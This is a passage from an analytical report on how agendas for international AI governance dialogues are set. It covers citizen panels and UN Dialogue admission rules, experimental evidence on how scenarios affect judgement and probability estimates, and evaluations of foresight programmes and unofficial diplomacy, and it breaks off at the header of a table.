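The Global AI Dialogues used part of this method but, in effect, replaced the random invitations with advertising. Between July and December 2024, teams in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia held one-day events with 284 people in all. Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags explain in *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures* that they advertised to particular groups and let people register. They then drew at random from registrants grouped by age, gender and knowledge of AI until each discussion group was mixed. Including knowledge of AI was a good idea, since people who know the subject are probably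 more likely to sign up.

Participants were paid and read briefing material that experts had checked. They tried out either generative AI or facial processing technology, mapped its possible consequences, and worked back from a desirable future to the measures needed to reach it. In the survey at the end, 93% of those who had discussed generative AI and 96% of those who had discussed facial processing wanted legally binding rules. There were an average of 47 participants per country, which is too few for national estimates.

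The larger limitation for agenda-setting is that Ullstein and colleagues chose the topics in advance, three for each technology. A group discussing generative AI in education could say which consequences mattered most, but not whether a dialogue should cover education or cyberattacks.

The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with about 30 supporting organisations, proposes to link citizens' discussions to international AI governance through community assemblies and a global deliberation. The non-profit Connected by Data is its interim secretariat. The campaign published recommendations for the next UN Dialogue on 31 July 2026, and in September it scheduled workshops to design a toolkit for the assemblies.

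A global panel would need a rule for dividing seats among countries. If organisers allocated 100 seats by population, India and China would get about 17 each, while El Salvador and Estonia, whose ambassadors co-chaired the first Dialogue, would usually get none. If every country had one seat, as in the General Assembly, an Estonian would be about a thousand times as likely to be selected as an Indian. Either rule is defensible, but the two panels would probably rank access to AI differently.

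### Admission to the UN Dialogue

The co-chairs of the 2026 Dialogue invited "all relevant stakeholders" on 20 May, and registration stayed open until 25 June, according to their letter for the United Nations (2026). Companies, universities and non-governmental organisations had to provide a nomination letter signed by the head of the organisation or the relevant department. The organisers reviewed every registration, and the UN did not admit individuals without a formal affiliation. A citizen chosen by lottery could therefore attend only if an organisation nominated them, which is a practical obstacle for the Citizens' Track. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that the UN sets arrangements separately for each session, so these rules may change.

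Published attendance figures conflict:

| Source | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Co-chairs, speaking just after the Dialogue | 2,200 | Over 100 |
| Co-Chairs' Summary | Over 3,000 | 163 |
| EEAS | Over 4,200 | More than 170 |

The earliest figure comes from the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the second figure and also lists more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations. The higher totals may include people who registered but didn't come, or who attended neighbouring events that week. The Co-Chairs' Summary is the safest to cite because it is the official record.

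Admission did not guarantee a chance to speak, because the United Nations took remarks from the floor only from participants who had signed up in advance. Civil society groups had anticipated this problem. In Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a letter to the co-chairs dated 16 April, 32 organisations asked for at least half of the rotating speaking time for participants from outside government, a civil society liaison to support the co-chairs, help with travel and visas, and public reports explaining what had happened to each contribution.

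After the session, five civil society coalitions wrote in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that there were few opportunities for direct exchange with governments. They asked the secretariat to help participants from the global South get visas, to confirm speakers properly and to make any panel changes at least two weeks ahead. They also praised the co-chairs' "careful stewardship".

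These groups have an interest in getting more time for organisations like themselves, and their report gives no figures for who attended or spoke. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications, one of the 32 signatories, gave a keynote in the high-level governmental segment, according to APC (2026). But one keynote doesn't resolve a complaint about the lack of exchange. The organisers could test most of the complaints by publishing attendance and speaking time by sector, region and gender.

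The co-chairs do not appear to have published a point-by-point reply. The closest they came was at a stakeholder event after the Dialogue, where, according to the Global Network Initiative, they spoke of deeper regional inclusion before the 2027 session. That was about three weeks before the coalitions published their report, and regional inclusion would not necessarily give civil society more time to speak. Visas may matter even more in 2027, because the session will be in New York and US immigration decisions will partly determine who can attend.

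The earlier consultations mattered more to the agenda than the admission rules did. The co-chairs circulated draft themes on 1 April, seven weeks before they invited stakeholders to register. Someone who missed the consultations but attended the first Dialogue in Geneva was too late to affect its agenda, though they might still influence the summary and the second session.

### Candour and legitimacy

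The table lists the main AI exercises by size. The organisers of two Geneva events have also published figures. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) covers a stakeholder day on 8 July 2026. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, covers a lunch at an earlier dialogue that ITU ran.

| Exercise | People | Sectors | Regions | Selection | Participant list |
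|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND crisis exercises, 2026 | 15–20 per session | Senior officials | Germany, Netherlands, France | Unclear | None found |
| Ottawa workshop, 2025 | About 30 | Security officials, researchers, industry | Unclear (held in Canada) | Unclear | None found |
| OECD group, September 2023 | 37 | Government, business, academia, non-profits | Mostly Europe and North America | Invitation | Published |
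| Paris workshop, 2021 | Over 50 | Various professions | Various | Unclear | None found |
| Geneva stakeholder day, 2026 | 180 | Practitioners, policymakers, advocates | Various | Unclear | None found |
| ITU lunch, 2025 | 200 | Unclear | Unclear | Invitation | Published |
| Global AI Dialogues, 2024 | 284 | Citizens | Six countries | Volunteers, partly random draw | None found |
| UN expert survey, 2024 | 348 | Experts | 68 countries | Networks and referral | None found |
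| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | Over 3,000 | All | 163 countries | Nomination, then review | Featured attendees only |

The usual argument for a small closed group is that participants speak more candidly. An official can admit that an agency has no plan for an AI incident, or that the government's public position is negotiable, if nobody will attribute the remark to that official. The OECD applies the Chatham House Rule to its expert group by default and publishes summaries without names. A large open meeting has a better claim to represent the people its agenda affects, but delegates are more likely to read out positions their governments have already approved.

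Limited speaking time strengthens the case for small groups. If each of the 163 delegations in Geneva had spoken for three minutes in turn, their speeches alone would have taken more than eight hours of a two-day meeting. Giving half the time to non-governmental participants, as the 32 organisations wanted, would have meant shorter speeches or fewer states speaking.

But a closed group can still be too large for a proper conversation. The OECD planned 90-minute meetings, and by June 2024 its group had at least 65 members. If everyone attended and there were no presentations, each member would have had about 83 seconds to speak. Several members said the group had become too large for thorough contributions and suggested sub-groups, which the co-chairs planned to set up by March 2025, according to the OECD (2025). Despite its size, the group drew on a narrow set of countries.

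There is also little direct evidence that closed meetings produce franker discussion. The OECD could look for some in its own records, because it published a video of the expert group's session in November 2023 and held later meetings under the Chatham House Rule. The comparison would be rough because the topics differed, but it could show whether members disagreed less on camera.

Confidentiality can sometimes make a dialogue more inclusive. The 32 organisations asked the UN to protect participants from reprisals and intimidation. An activist who would be in danger at home after criticising the government's use of AI may be able to take part only if the session is closed rather than webcast and nobody publishes their name.

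Organisers can also combine a small group with a wider consultation. In October 2024 the OECD's Global Strategy Group discussed the future of AI governance under the Chatham House Rule, but the OECD (2024) opened the first part to countries in the process of joining and to members of the Global Partnership on AI. For an international agenda, a small group could first identify the subjects that governments avoid in public. The organiser could then put the group's list, without names, to a wider consultation whose participants can add and remove items. Consulting before the list is final matters because participants could otherwise only approve or reorder what a few people chose.

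Publishing a list of participants would help readers judge the result. Strictly, the Chatham House Rule protects the identity of everyone present, including those who don't speak, so organisers need participants' consent. But the OECD published both of its 2023 lists for meetings held under the Rule. A list can still reveal who said something. Only one person on the September list worked for the Slovak government, so an unattributed remark about drafting AI rules in Slovakia would hardly be anonymous. Where that is a risk, the organiser can publish a count by sector and region, along with the selection criteria.

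## Controlled experiments on what scenarios do to judgement

Organisers who rerun an exercise with a new script or new participants can see whether the findings change, but they often can't tell why, because several things have changed at once. In a controlled experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups that are treated differently in only one respect, such as whether they read a scenario, so any later difference between the groups probably comes from that. Comparisons without random assignment are easy to misread. One field study linked scenario planning to faster company growth and higher profits, but stronger firms may simply be more likely to use scenarios, as Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) point out in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*.

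Supporters claim that scenarios widen the range of outcomes people consider, reduce bias and change which options people prefer. Experiments can test these three claims about learning, but none of the experiments below tracked whether participants' changed judgements carried over into an international dialogue.

### The range of outcomes

The most cited experiments on scenario planning are in *Multiple scenario development* (1993). Schoemaker asked MBA students to forecast quantities such as a company's market share and give a range around each forecast. People tend to make such ranges too narrow. After using scenarios, the students gave wider ranges, which suggests they had become less overconfident. But the experiments had no control group, so the students may have widened their ranges just because they had spent longer on the question.

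Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) did use a control group and found the opposite, according to Phadnis and colleagues. Psychology undergraduates who read one or more scenarios became more confident in their fifty-year forecasts of matters such as world population and Chicago's murder rate.

Phadnis and colleagues tested working experts in three one-day workshops at American transport agencies. The participants, who included freight company owners and government planners, judged real proposals for roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon. The procedure had four steps:

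1. A few days beforehand, each expert privately answered whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the types of employer in each group.
3. Each group of 10 to 15 discussed its scenario, and each member divided 100 points among the investments according to their usefulness in that future. The experts then answered the questionnaire again.
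4. In the afternoon all the groups compared results, and everyone answered a third time.

At a state transport department, 55% of judgements had changed by the end of the day, but the distribution of confidence was about the same. At an ocean port, 69% had changed, while average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. Some experts had become surer and others less sure. An organiser who compared only a panel's average scores before and after a workshop could therefore miss that most of the judgements had changed.

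Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, count the study by Phadnis and colleagues as a failure to replicate Schoemaker's finding, and report that a similar experiment of their own also failed. The Phadnis study is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measured something different. A planner can widen a forecast of freight traffic growth from 10–20% to 0–40% and still be sure that a bridge is worth building. The experiment by Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues was closer to Schoemaker's, so its failure is a more serious problem for his claim.

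A newer experiment suggests that organisers who want people to consider extreme outcomes should ask for them directly. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025) modifies the usual scenario method so that participants go beyond what seems probable or even plausible. In a simulated exercise, this prompted them to consider extreme outcomes. For an AI dialogue, the method could add neglected issues to a long list, but it would not show which of them deserve time on the agenda.

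### Bias and accuracy

People show framing bias when their choices depend on how the same facts are described. A delegate might support a reporting system that catches 70 of every 100 serious AI incidents but oppose one that misses 30. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, randomly assigned 252 graduate management students to a full scenario process, part of one, or a control group. Scenario planning reduced framing bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than Schoemaker's. However, the students rated the quality of their own decisions, so the improvement in decision quality may only show that they felt better about their choices.

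Another bias is sticking with a strategy after it has stopped working. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) used a business game of several rounds in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Players who analysed multiple scenarios adapted better because the analysis helped them believe in a new strategy, though the effect depended on how well they had been doing. The game rewarded switching, but at an international meeting persistence is sometimes right, for example when a government has spent years building support for a common incident report.

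The largest trial measured accuracy in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned almost 1,600 volunteers to 45 minutes of scenario training, 45 minutes of probability training or no training (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and use decision trees, while probability training taught them to look at how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

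They scored forecasts by squaring the gap between each probability and the outcome, then adding the squares. Someone who gave an event a 90% chance scored 0.02 if it happened and 1.62 if it did not, so lower is better. The table gives the average scores of people forecasting alone on questions open for at least a month.

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 |
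| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Across all the forecasts, people trained in scenarios were more accurate than people with no training, and people trained in probability were more accurate still. In the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept only the probability training. The questions stayed open for about three months on average, so the results are a poor guide to judgements about AI in 2030, for which there may be few similar past events to count. But an organiser who wants a panel to estimate near-term risks should probably train it in probability first.

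### Which options people prefer

The evidence for changed preferences is stronger. At the port, participants changed 288 of 404 judgements after the morning session, and the direction of change depended on the scenario. The changed judgements became more favourable in 39 of 62 cases when the group had rated the investment useful in its scenario, but in only 22 of 70 when the group had rated it wasteful.

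The scenario may not have caused all of this. Each scenario had only one discussion group per workshop, so a persuasive member could have had the same effect as the scenario. The experts' own votes also helped decide which investments counted as useful. The 404 judgements came from fewer than 404 people, possibly as few as 27, because each person could judge up to 15 investments.

People who were certain beforehand changed their judgements less. At the state transport department, experts revised 36% of the judgements they held with the highest confidence, compared with almost 70% of the others. Part of the gap comes from the scale, because someone who already fully supports an investment cannot become more favourable. Still, a scenario workshop is probably more useful before governments settle their positions than after.

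At a federal transport agency, Phadnis and colleagues asked 27 experts to choose among four ways of funding each of 13 types of infrastructure. The most rigid option was to build specific projects, and the most flexible was to set aside money without choosing projects.

| Option | Before | After several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most rigid) | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4 (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

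If diplomats reacted similarly, a scenario workshop might shift their debate from setting a fixed limit on computing power to deciding how to revise one. That would be a useful agenda change because AI thresholds go out of date quickly. But the workshops had no control group, and the questionnaire indicated which options were more flexible, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had some of the same effect.

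### How detail inflates probability

The main objection to scenarios is that a detailed account of an event makes it seem more likely, even when the account contains no new evidence. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argue that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can produce different probabilities. Their formula is:

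P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

Here s is support, the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Suppose that for some panel, "a binding international agreement on AI by 2030" has a support of 20 and "no such agreement" has 80, so the panel judges an agreement 20% likely. If an organiser lists several routes to an agreement, the panel may think of reasons to expect one that they had missed. If support for an agreement rises to 25, its judged probability becomes 25 ÷ 105, or about 24%. Listing ways for the talks to fail has the opposite effect. If that instead raised support for no agreement from 80 to 100, the original 20% would fall to 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%.

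Judging each part separately can inflate the total further. Suppose the organiser writes three scenarios: a treaty negotiated at the UN, a deal between the United States and China that others join, and a treaty among a smaller group of countries. The panel judges them 10%, 10% and 8% likely. If these are the only routes and only one can happen, the probability of an agreement must be their sum, 28%. But the same panel said 20% when it judged the agreement as a whole.

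The mismatch does not show which number is wrong. The panel may have forgotten a plausible route when it said 20%, in which case the scenarios helped. Detail can also lower an estimate, because far-fetched examples can make a whole category seem less likely. Researchers have to compare the estimates with what actually happened to find out whether scenarios make them more accurate.

In work published in 2005, Philip Tetlock had political experts work through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for Japan's economy, according to Econlib (2006), an economics site. The experts' probabilities added up to about 100% beforehand, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts also raised their estimates for events that did not happen, so they became less accurate. Open-minded specialists in the topic, whom most dialogue organisers would like to invite,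 were affected most, although open-minded experts were otherwise the better forecasters.

Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made a break-up seem more likely was bound to reduce accuracy. In a field that changes faster than experts expect, making change seem more likely might sometimes improve a forecast. AI has recently been such a field and has already overtaken some of the slower published scenarios. But a bias that improves forecasts only by chance is a poor basis for choosing between issues.

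Warning forecasters not to give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100% may help them judge more accurately. Mellers, Tetlock and their colleagues included this warning in their scenario training. Forecasters who received the training became more accurate, though the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the warning.

Schoemaker suggested that scenarios help by using one bias to counteract another. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge a detailed combination of events more likely than one of the events alone. A vivid story about an extreme outcome might make that outcome seem more likely and so widen an overconfident forecaster's range. If he is right, the benefit and the inflated probabilities have the same cause, which makes the inflation harder to avoid. The explanation is unproven. In a follow-up also called *The value of experiments in futures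 and foresight science* (2023), Derbyshire and colleagues agree that Schoemaker's original experiments did not test it directly, and they doubt it is correct.

The detail in a scenario could change the order of an agenda. Suppose the panel also judges how likely a major cyberattack by an AI system is, and the organiser ranks the two issues by these probabilities. All the numbers are invented.

| How the organiser describes the issues | Agreement | Cyberattack | Ranked first |
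|---|---|---|---|
| Both as single events | 20% | 25% | Cyberattack |
| Only the agreement in three parts | 28% | 25% | Agreement |
| Both in three parts | 28% | 34% | Cyberattack |

The middle row is the dangerous one because it favours whichever issue the scenario writers found most interesting. Describing every issue in equal detail removes much of this unfairness, even if the probability estimates all remain too high.

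### Scenarios without probabilities

Scenario planners reply that this objection tests the method on something it is not meant to do. Derbyshire and colleagues explain that people can legitimately assign probabilities only when they can list every possible outcome, and scenario planning is for situations where they can't, because new possibilities may appear. On this view, a total of 158% shows that people should not have been asked for probabilities. *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, by Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, proposes a measure of uncertainty for scenario planning that does not use probabilities.

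The reply works for a workshop that only tries to find issues. A group can discover that nobody has planned for a failure of AI-controlled ports without deciding how likely such a failure is. The reply also works for some choices, such as those in the transport workshops, where participants looked for investments that were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none. They didn't need probabilities to do this, although the results depended on which scenarios the writers included.

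When participants rank issues by a standard that includes likelihood, leaving out numerical probabilities hides the inflation caused by a vivid scenario but does not prevent it. The OECD's expert survey defined importance partly by the probability of an impact, so a respondent who had just read a vivid scenario could score its subject higher without ever writing down a percentage. Even when the instructions do not mention likelihood, few people would give the same meeting time to two equally harmful events if one seemed ten times as likely.

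Organisers could test for this with little effort. They would randomly give half the participants a detailed scenario about cyberattacks and the other half an equally detailed one about job losses, then ask everyone to rank the same ten issues privately before any discussion. If each half ranked its own subject higher than the other half did, the organisers would know that the reading material was affecting the list and could estimate by how much.

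Contrast between scenarios can also distort judgements. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock index under a best-case or worst-case scenario. Those who also saw the opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts, although seeing a bad scenario is no reason to expect more from a good one. Adding an optimistic scenario to balance a gloomy set could therefore make the gloomy ones seem worse. Asking people to argue against their own first choice may be a better check on overconfidence. In earlier experiments discussed by Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, reasons against a favoured view affected people's confidence more than reasons for it.

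### War games that vary one condition

In an experimental war game, the organisers run one crisis scenario with many groups, change a single fact for half of them and compare what the groups decide. Healey and Hodgkinson's business game had a similar structure, but they varied how players analysed their choices.

In RAND's European crisis scenario, for example, half the groups could face the state-backed AI developer and the other half could face a foreign one, with everything else unchanged. If only the groups with the state-backed developer wanted independent evaluation of AI models, that priority would depend on the scenario's choice of developer.

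It is difficult to get enough groups, because people in a session influence one another, so each session counts as one result however many officials attend. Suppose every group given one version chooses independent evaluation and no group given the other version does. The table shows how often this perfect split in the predicted direction would occur by chance if the version made no difference.

| Groups with each version | Probability by chance |
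|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 6 (17%) |
| 3 | 1 in 20 (5%) |
| 4 | 1 in 70 (1.4%) |

A perfect result would be weak evidence with two groups per version but strong evidence with four. Four groups per version would mean eight sessions, which at RAND's size would need between 120 and 160 senior officials. Groups of five would reduce that to 40 people but make the sessions somewhat less realistic.

The 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about an AI race, were enough for a good experiment. The facilitators could have left the ending open in a random half of them and seen whether any team then chose to delay deploying transformative AI. A single session can suggest that a fixed ending discourages delay, but cannot test it.

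Running a game many times does not make it realistic. If a game gives every government accurate information within an hour, researchers who run it a hundred times will still learn little about a crisis in which nobody knows who is responsible.

### Students, managers and diplomats

According to Derbyshire and colleagues, no experiment on scenario planning has used both a random sample of the method's intended users and random assignment. They explain that an organisation can hardly choose its executives at random, give scenarios to half of them and stop the two halves from talking. A foreign ministry would have the same problem. Most researchers have therefore used students, and the tasks they set leave out much of what makes a real decision difficult.

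For some purposes, students are reasonable substitutes for diplomats. Detail seems to affect people's probability judgements in general, and Tetlock found inflated estimates among experts too, so diplomats are probably not immune. Derbyshire and colleagues also argue for measuring individuals even when a scenario process takes place in a group, because a group's strategy is unlikely to change unless some of its members start to think differently.

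Group discussion can also improve judgement. In the forecasting tournament, where lower scores were better, untrained people working alone scored 0.31 in the last week of a question, while untrained team members scored 0.22. But everyone in those teams wanted an accurate forecast. Delegations at a dialogue often want different outcomes and may withhold information that would help the others.

The preference experiments are the hardest to apply to diplomats. Phadnis and colleagues promised their experts anonymity and did not hold them accountable for their recommendations, whereas a diplomat speaks for a government, usually under instructions. A scenario might persuade a delegate that incident reporting should come first on the agenda, but the delegate would still have to convince ministry officials who had not attended the workshop.

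## Evaluations of foresight programmes and unofficial diplomacy

None of the experiments followed delegates home to learn whether those who had been persuaded went on to persuade their ministries. Evaluators of national foresight programmes have attempted something similar since the late 1990s. Most of these programmes advise governments on which research and technologies to support, so few of their participants are diplomats. But the evaluators face a similar difficulty in tracing influence, because governments that receive foresight reports already have plenty of other advice.

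### What national evaluations found

Georghiou and Keenan (2006), in *Evaluation of national foresight activities*, assess a programme's rationale (whether there was a good reason to run it), process (whether the organisers ran it well) and impact (what it changed). They conclude from cases in the UK, Germany and Hungary that no single method suits every evaluation. The choice depends on the evaluation's purpose, how soon it takes place, and whether it covers one exercise or a whole programme.

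Germany's Futur programme shows why the timing of an evaluation matters. An expert panel reviewed the programme about two years after its launch in 2001, when it could judge the process but it was too early to judge most of the effects. The panel found that Futur was addressing all its aims and recommended continuing it. The programme ended in 2005 with only a modest impact, according to Cassingena Harper (2013), in *Impact of technology foresight*.

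Cassingena Harper reviewed the experience of 13 countries, not all of which had a formal evaluation, and sorted the effects of foresight by how long they take to appear. Immediate effects include new contacts between researchers and companies, intermediate effects include new research programmes, and ultimate effects include more competitive products. Ultimate effects go beyond changes of policy. For AI, an ultimate effect might be fewer serious incidents, rather than a new rule on reporting them. No evaluation had conclusively demonstrated ultimate effects, though some may have occurred.

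The evidence that foresight results are used is better, especially where a rule connects the exercise to a decision. A South Korean law of 2001 requires the government to run regular foresight exercises and put the results into science policy. In 2008 one such exercise selected 200 technologies, and the government kept 90 of them as national priorities. Even so, Cassingena Harper reports doubts in Korea about whether foresight brings tangible benefits. The UN Dialogue has a much weaker rule, which only requires its co-chairs to take account of outside contributions.

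Hungary had no such rule. An international panel evaluated its programme in 2004, four years after it ended. The panel used documents, interviews and a questionnaire answered by about 60 of the programme's experts. Participants had come to think about the future in more complex ways, but a change of government and the lack of a champion had held up direct implementation. The panel concluded that some ideas had still reached policy, either through participants' personal networks or because a usable text was available when officials were drafting. The second route is relevant to anyone who wants to influence a dialogue, because co-chairs also have to draft quickly and may welcome a well-written paragraph.

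The UK's evaluators interviewed 8 members of the foresight team and 28 stakeholders, and found that the programme launched in 2002 had directly informed national policies. The sponsors of the programme's previous cycle had wanted to measure progress with indicators, but dropped the idea partly because the participants were unpaid volunteers who might object to anything intrusive. Organisers who invite ambassadors to a crisis exercise probably have the same worry about questionnaires.

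The results for international bodies are less encouraging. Evaluators of UNESCO's foresight work from 1999 to 2005 found no evidence that it had influenced the organisation's strategy or policies. A 2004 assessment of foresight funded by the European Commission found no easily identifiable direct effect on decisions. Indirect effects may exist, but the assessment assumed them rather than demonstrating them.

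Haegeman, Spiesberger and Könnölä (2017), in *Evaluating foresight in transnational research programming*, designed a framework for evaluating foresight exercises that cross borders. It separates short-term outcomes, such as new knowledge, relationships and skills, from effects on policy and society. They tested it on a 2010–2014 exercise about scientific cooperation between the EU and Russia, and acknowledge that all three had helped design or run it. In 2022 the EU suspended research cooperation with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. An evaluator who looked only at the long-term effect on cooperation would now call the exercise a failure, even if its advice was good. Foresight for AI dialogues faces the same risk, since a dispute between major powers could undo the effect of an excellent workshop.

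### Colombia's 32 projects

Few foresight programmes have been evaluated as thoroughly as Colombia's. The national science agency, Colciencias, and a regional development bank launched the programme in 2003. It supported 8 projects in its first cycle and 24 in its second, from 2005 to 2008, on subjects including cacao, malaria vaccines and social conflict. The Manchester Institute of Innovation Research evaluated the second cycle against 20 criteria, using interviews, documents, online surveys, international panels and a comparison with foresight elsewhere.

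The evaluators judged that the programme had met its objectives. They thought its budget was too small for the work and its expert panels contained too many administrators. Their clearest example of the programme's work being used was a vision of Colombian science in 2019, which officials used to prepare the national science plan. The programme's own list describes that project as work on the plan, so it had a user from the start.

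Popper, Keenan and colleagues (2008), in *Benchmarking the Colombian Foresight Programme against practices in Europe and South America*, published the comparison. They set Colombia's 32 projects against 643 others, of which 467 were in northwest Europe, and used ten indicators:

- cooperation with other countries
- sponsors
- intended audiences
- number of participants
- duration
- funding
- territorial scale
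- time horizon
- methods
- outputs, such as reports

None of these ten indicators measures an effect, so a project could do well on all of them even if nobody read its reports. For example, all 32 Colombian projects were aimed at government bodies, but that only shows whom the organisers hoped to reach.

The comparison found that government agencies were the intended audience of foresight more often than they were its sponsors. Popper and colleagues take this as a sign that companies, researchers and international organisations may use foresight to shape public agendas. Many AI exercises fit this description, because think tanks organise them and hope that governments will act on the findings.

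The evaluators were specialists with some links to the programme. Part of the comparison data came from SELF-RULE, a network of European and Latin American foresight researchers that was one of the 32 projects. Javier Medina, one of the comparison's four authors, worked at a Colombian university that helped to fund the network. The favourable findings may still be right, but an evaluator from outside the field might have examined more closely whether Colombia would have written much the same science plan without foresight.

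### Scenarios attached to a draft policy

The research programme on Climate Change, Agriculture and Food Security (CCAFS), part of the international agricultural research partnership CGIAR, built use into its method. Veeger, Mason-D'Croz and colleagues (2019), in *Crash-testing policies*, describe the process in Latin America, where the team supported nine policy processes from 2013:

1. People from government, business, civil society and research wrote four scenarios for their region up to 2050. There were 28 participants for Central America and 27 for the Andes.
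2. Researchers used economic and crop models to put numbers on the scenarios.
3. The team found a government that was already drafting a relevant policy, and adapted the scenarios to that country.
4. Officials and others examined the draft in each scenario and recommended changes.
5. The team stayed in contact with the government while it finished the policy.

Suppose a draft drought plan relies on the agriculture ministry to inspect wells. One of the Central American scenarios combines scarce water with a weak state, so nobody would inspect the wells in that scenario. The workshop might then recommend that farmers' cooperatives share the job, which would also work in the other scenarios.

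CCAFS worked in several other regions. In West Africa, 94 people contributed to the scenarios over three workshops, according to *Linking regional stakeholder scenarios and shared socioeconomic pathways*. The programme's own summary, *National climate, agriculture and socio-economic development policies and plans formulated*, says the scenarios are informing policies in seven countries but lists plans from eight, including Bangladesh's five-year plan and Uganda's agriculture plan.

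An account from the 2015 Paris conference Our Common Future Under Climate Change describes how far the scenario work had informed policy in three of the countries. Cambodia had adopted the method, making scenario development part of its climate action plan. Tanzania was drafting an environmental policy that contained improvements from the scenario work. In Honduras, officials were still looking into how to turn a scenario-guided strategy into regional plans. Of the three, Tanzania provides the best evidence that the work influenced the content of a policy.

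All of this comes from the people who ran the scenarios. They or anyone else could check it fairly easily by comparing the draft from before the workshop with the final policy and marking each change the workshop had recommended. Some of those changes would probably have happened anyway, but the comparison would at least show which recommendations the government did not adopt.

*Managing uncertainty*, a review, reports that evaluators of the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large UN-backed study published in 2005 that included global scenarios, found little evidence of a significant direct impact on policy, especially in developing countries. The Assessment was written for governments in general, while CCAFS worked with particular officials on particular drafts. The comparison isn't a fair test, because CCAFS chose willing governments and then reported its own success. Still, it fits the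 evidence from Korea and Colombia, where foresight was used because somebody had arranged a use for it beforehand. An AI dialogue could apply this by testing the chair's draft list of topics against several scenarios while the chair can still change it.

### How ideas pass from unofficial to official talks

Specialists in unofficial diplomacy call the passage of ideas from workshop participants to negotiators "transfer". Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, thought about it for decades. Beginning in the 1970s, he ran problem-solving workshops for Israelis and Palestinians, usually three to six from each side. The participants were politically influential people, such as parliamentarians, journalists and academics, who did not speak for their governments. Over two or three days, each side explained its needs and fears. The participants then looked for solutions that would satisfy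 both sides and discussed what would stop their leaders from accepting them. The discussions were confidential, and nobody had to agree to anything.

Kelman saw a conflict between changing participants' minds and getting those changes into policy. Officials are best placed to bring new ideas into negotiations but have the least freedom to consider them, while academics can think freely but may have nobody to pass their ideas to. Participants who change too much also lose credibility at home, where colleagues may suspect that the other side has won them over. Kelman therefore preferred participants who were close to power but outside government.

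The evidence that workshops influence official negotiations mostly concerns what participants did later. From 1990 to 1993, Kelman and Nadim Rouhana held a series of meetings with largely the same group, and several members joined or advised official delegations after peace talks began in 1991. In a 1995 article, Kelman argued that two decades of workshops had given future negotiators experience of talking to each other, produced ideas and made the political atmosphere more favourable, all of which helped to prepare the 1993 Oslo agreement.

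The Oslo talks, a separate effort, are stronger evidence because a document passed directly from unofficial to official talks. In January 1993 two Israeli academics, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak, began meeting officials of the Palestine Liberation Organization in Norway. They produced a draft, Israel sent a senior diplomat to take over that May, and the two sides signed an agreement in September. The academics also had a champion in Israel's deputy foreign minister, Yossi Beilin, while the Hungarian foresight programme had none.

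There are good reasons to doubt that Kelman's workshops had much effect of their own. Kelman invited people who were likely to become influential, so some of them would have become negotiators without any workshop. They could also have picked up the same ideas from newspapers or from their other meetings with their counterparts. Kelman accepted that nobody could prove the workshops' contribution to the Oslo accords, and later proposed testing each link between workshop and policy separately.

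One of those links is whether participants' new attitudes last. Deepak Malhotra and Sumanasiri Liyanage tested this in *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (2005). They compared young Sri Lankans who had attended a four-day peace workshop a year earlier with people who had been nominated for it but whom the organisers could not afford to include. The participants showed more empathy towards members of the other ethnic group and gave more money to help its poor children. This is good evidence of learning, although assignment wasn't random and the participants had no negotiators to influence. The study also shows that organisers can find a comparison group without turning anyone away for the sake of research.

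### What AI exercises have published about their effects

Scenario work on computing has become more common and fairly open to outsiders. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) searched a decade of publications in a major computing library and found 59 studies that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. AI was the main subject of 21, nearly all published since 2022. People without professional expertise in the technology helped to write or judge the scenarios in 64% of the studies, but they had real control in only five. In the largest group, 21 studies, researchers only consulted them, for example by asking them to rate scenarios that experts had usually written.

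Barnett and colleagues recorded who evaluated the scenarios, but did not count how many of the studies checked whether they had changed anyone's judgement or any policy. Participants can evaluate a scenario without anyone measuring how it affected them. Such a count would be useful because ten of the studies mainly aimed to provoke ethical reflection, an aim that depends on people learning from the scenarios.

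The table covers the main AI exercises. "Not done" means that the organisers' account rules out a measure. "None found" means that their publications show no sign of it, though they may have collected feedback without publishing it.

| Exercise | Participant feedback | Before-and-after measure | Comparison group | Later use |
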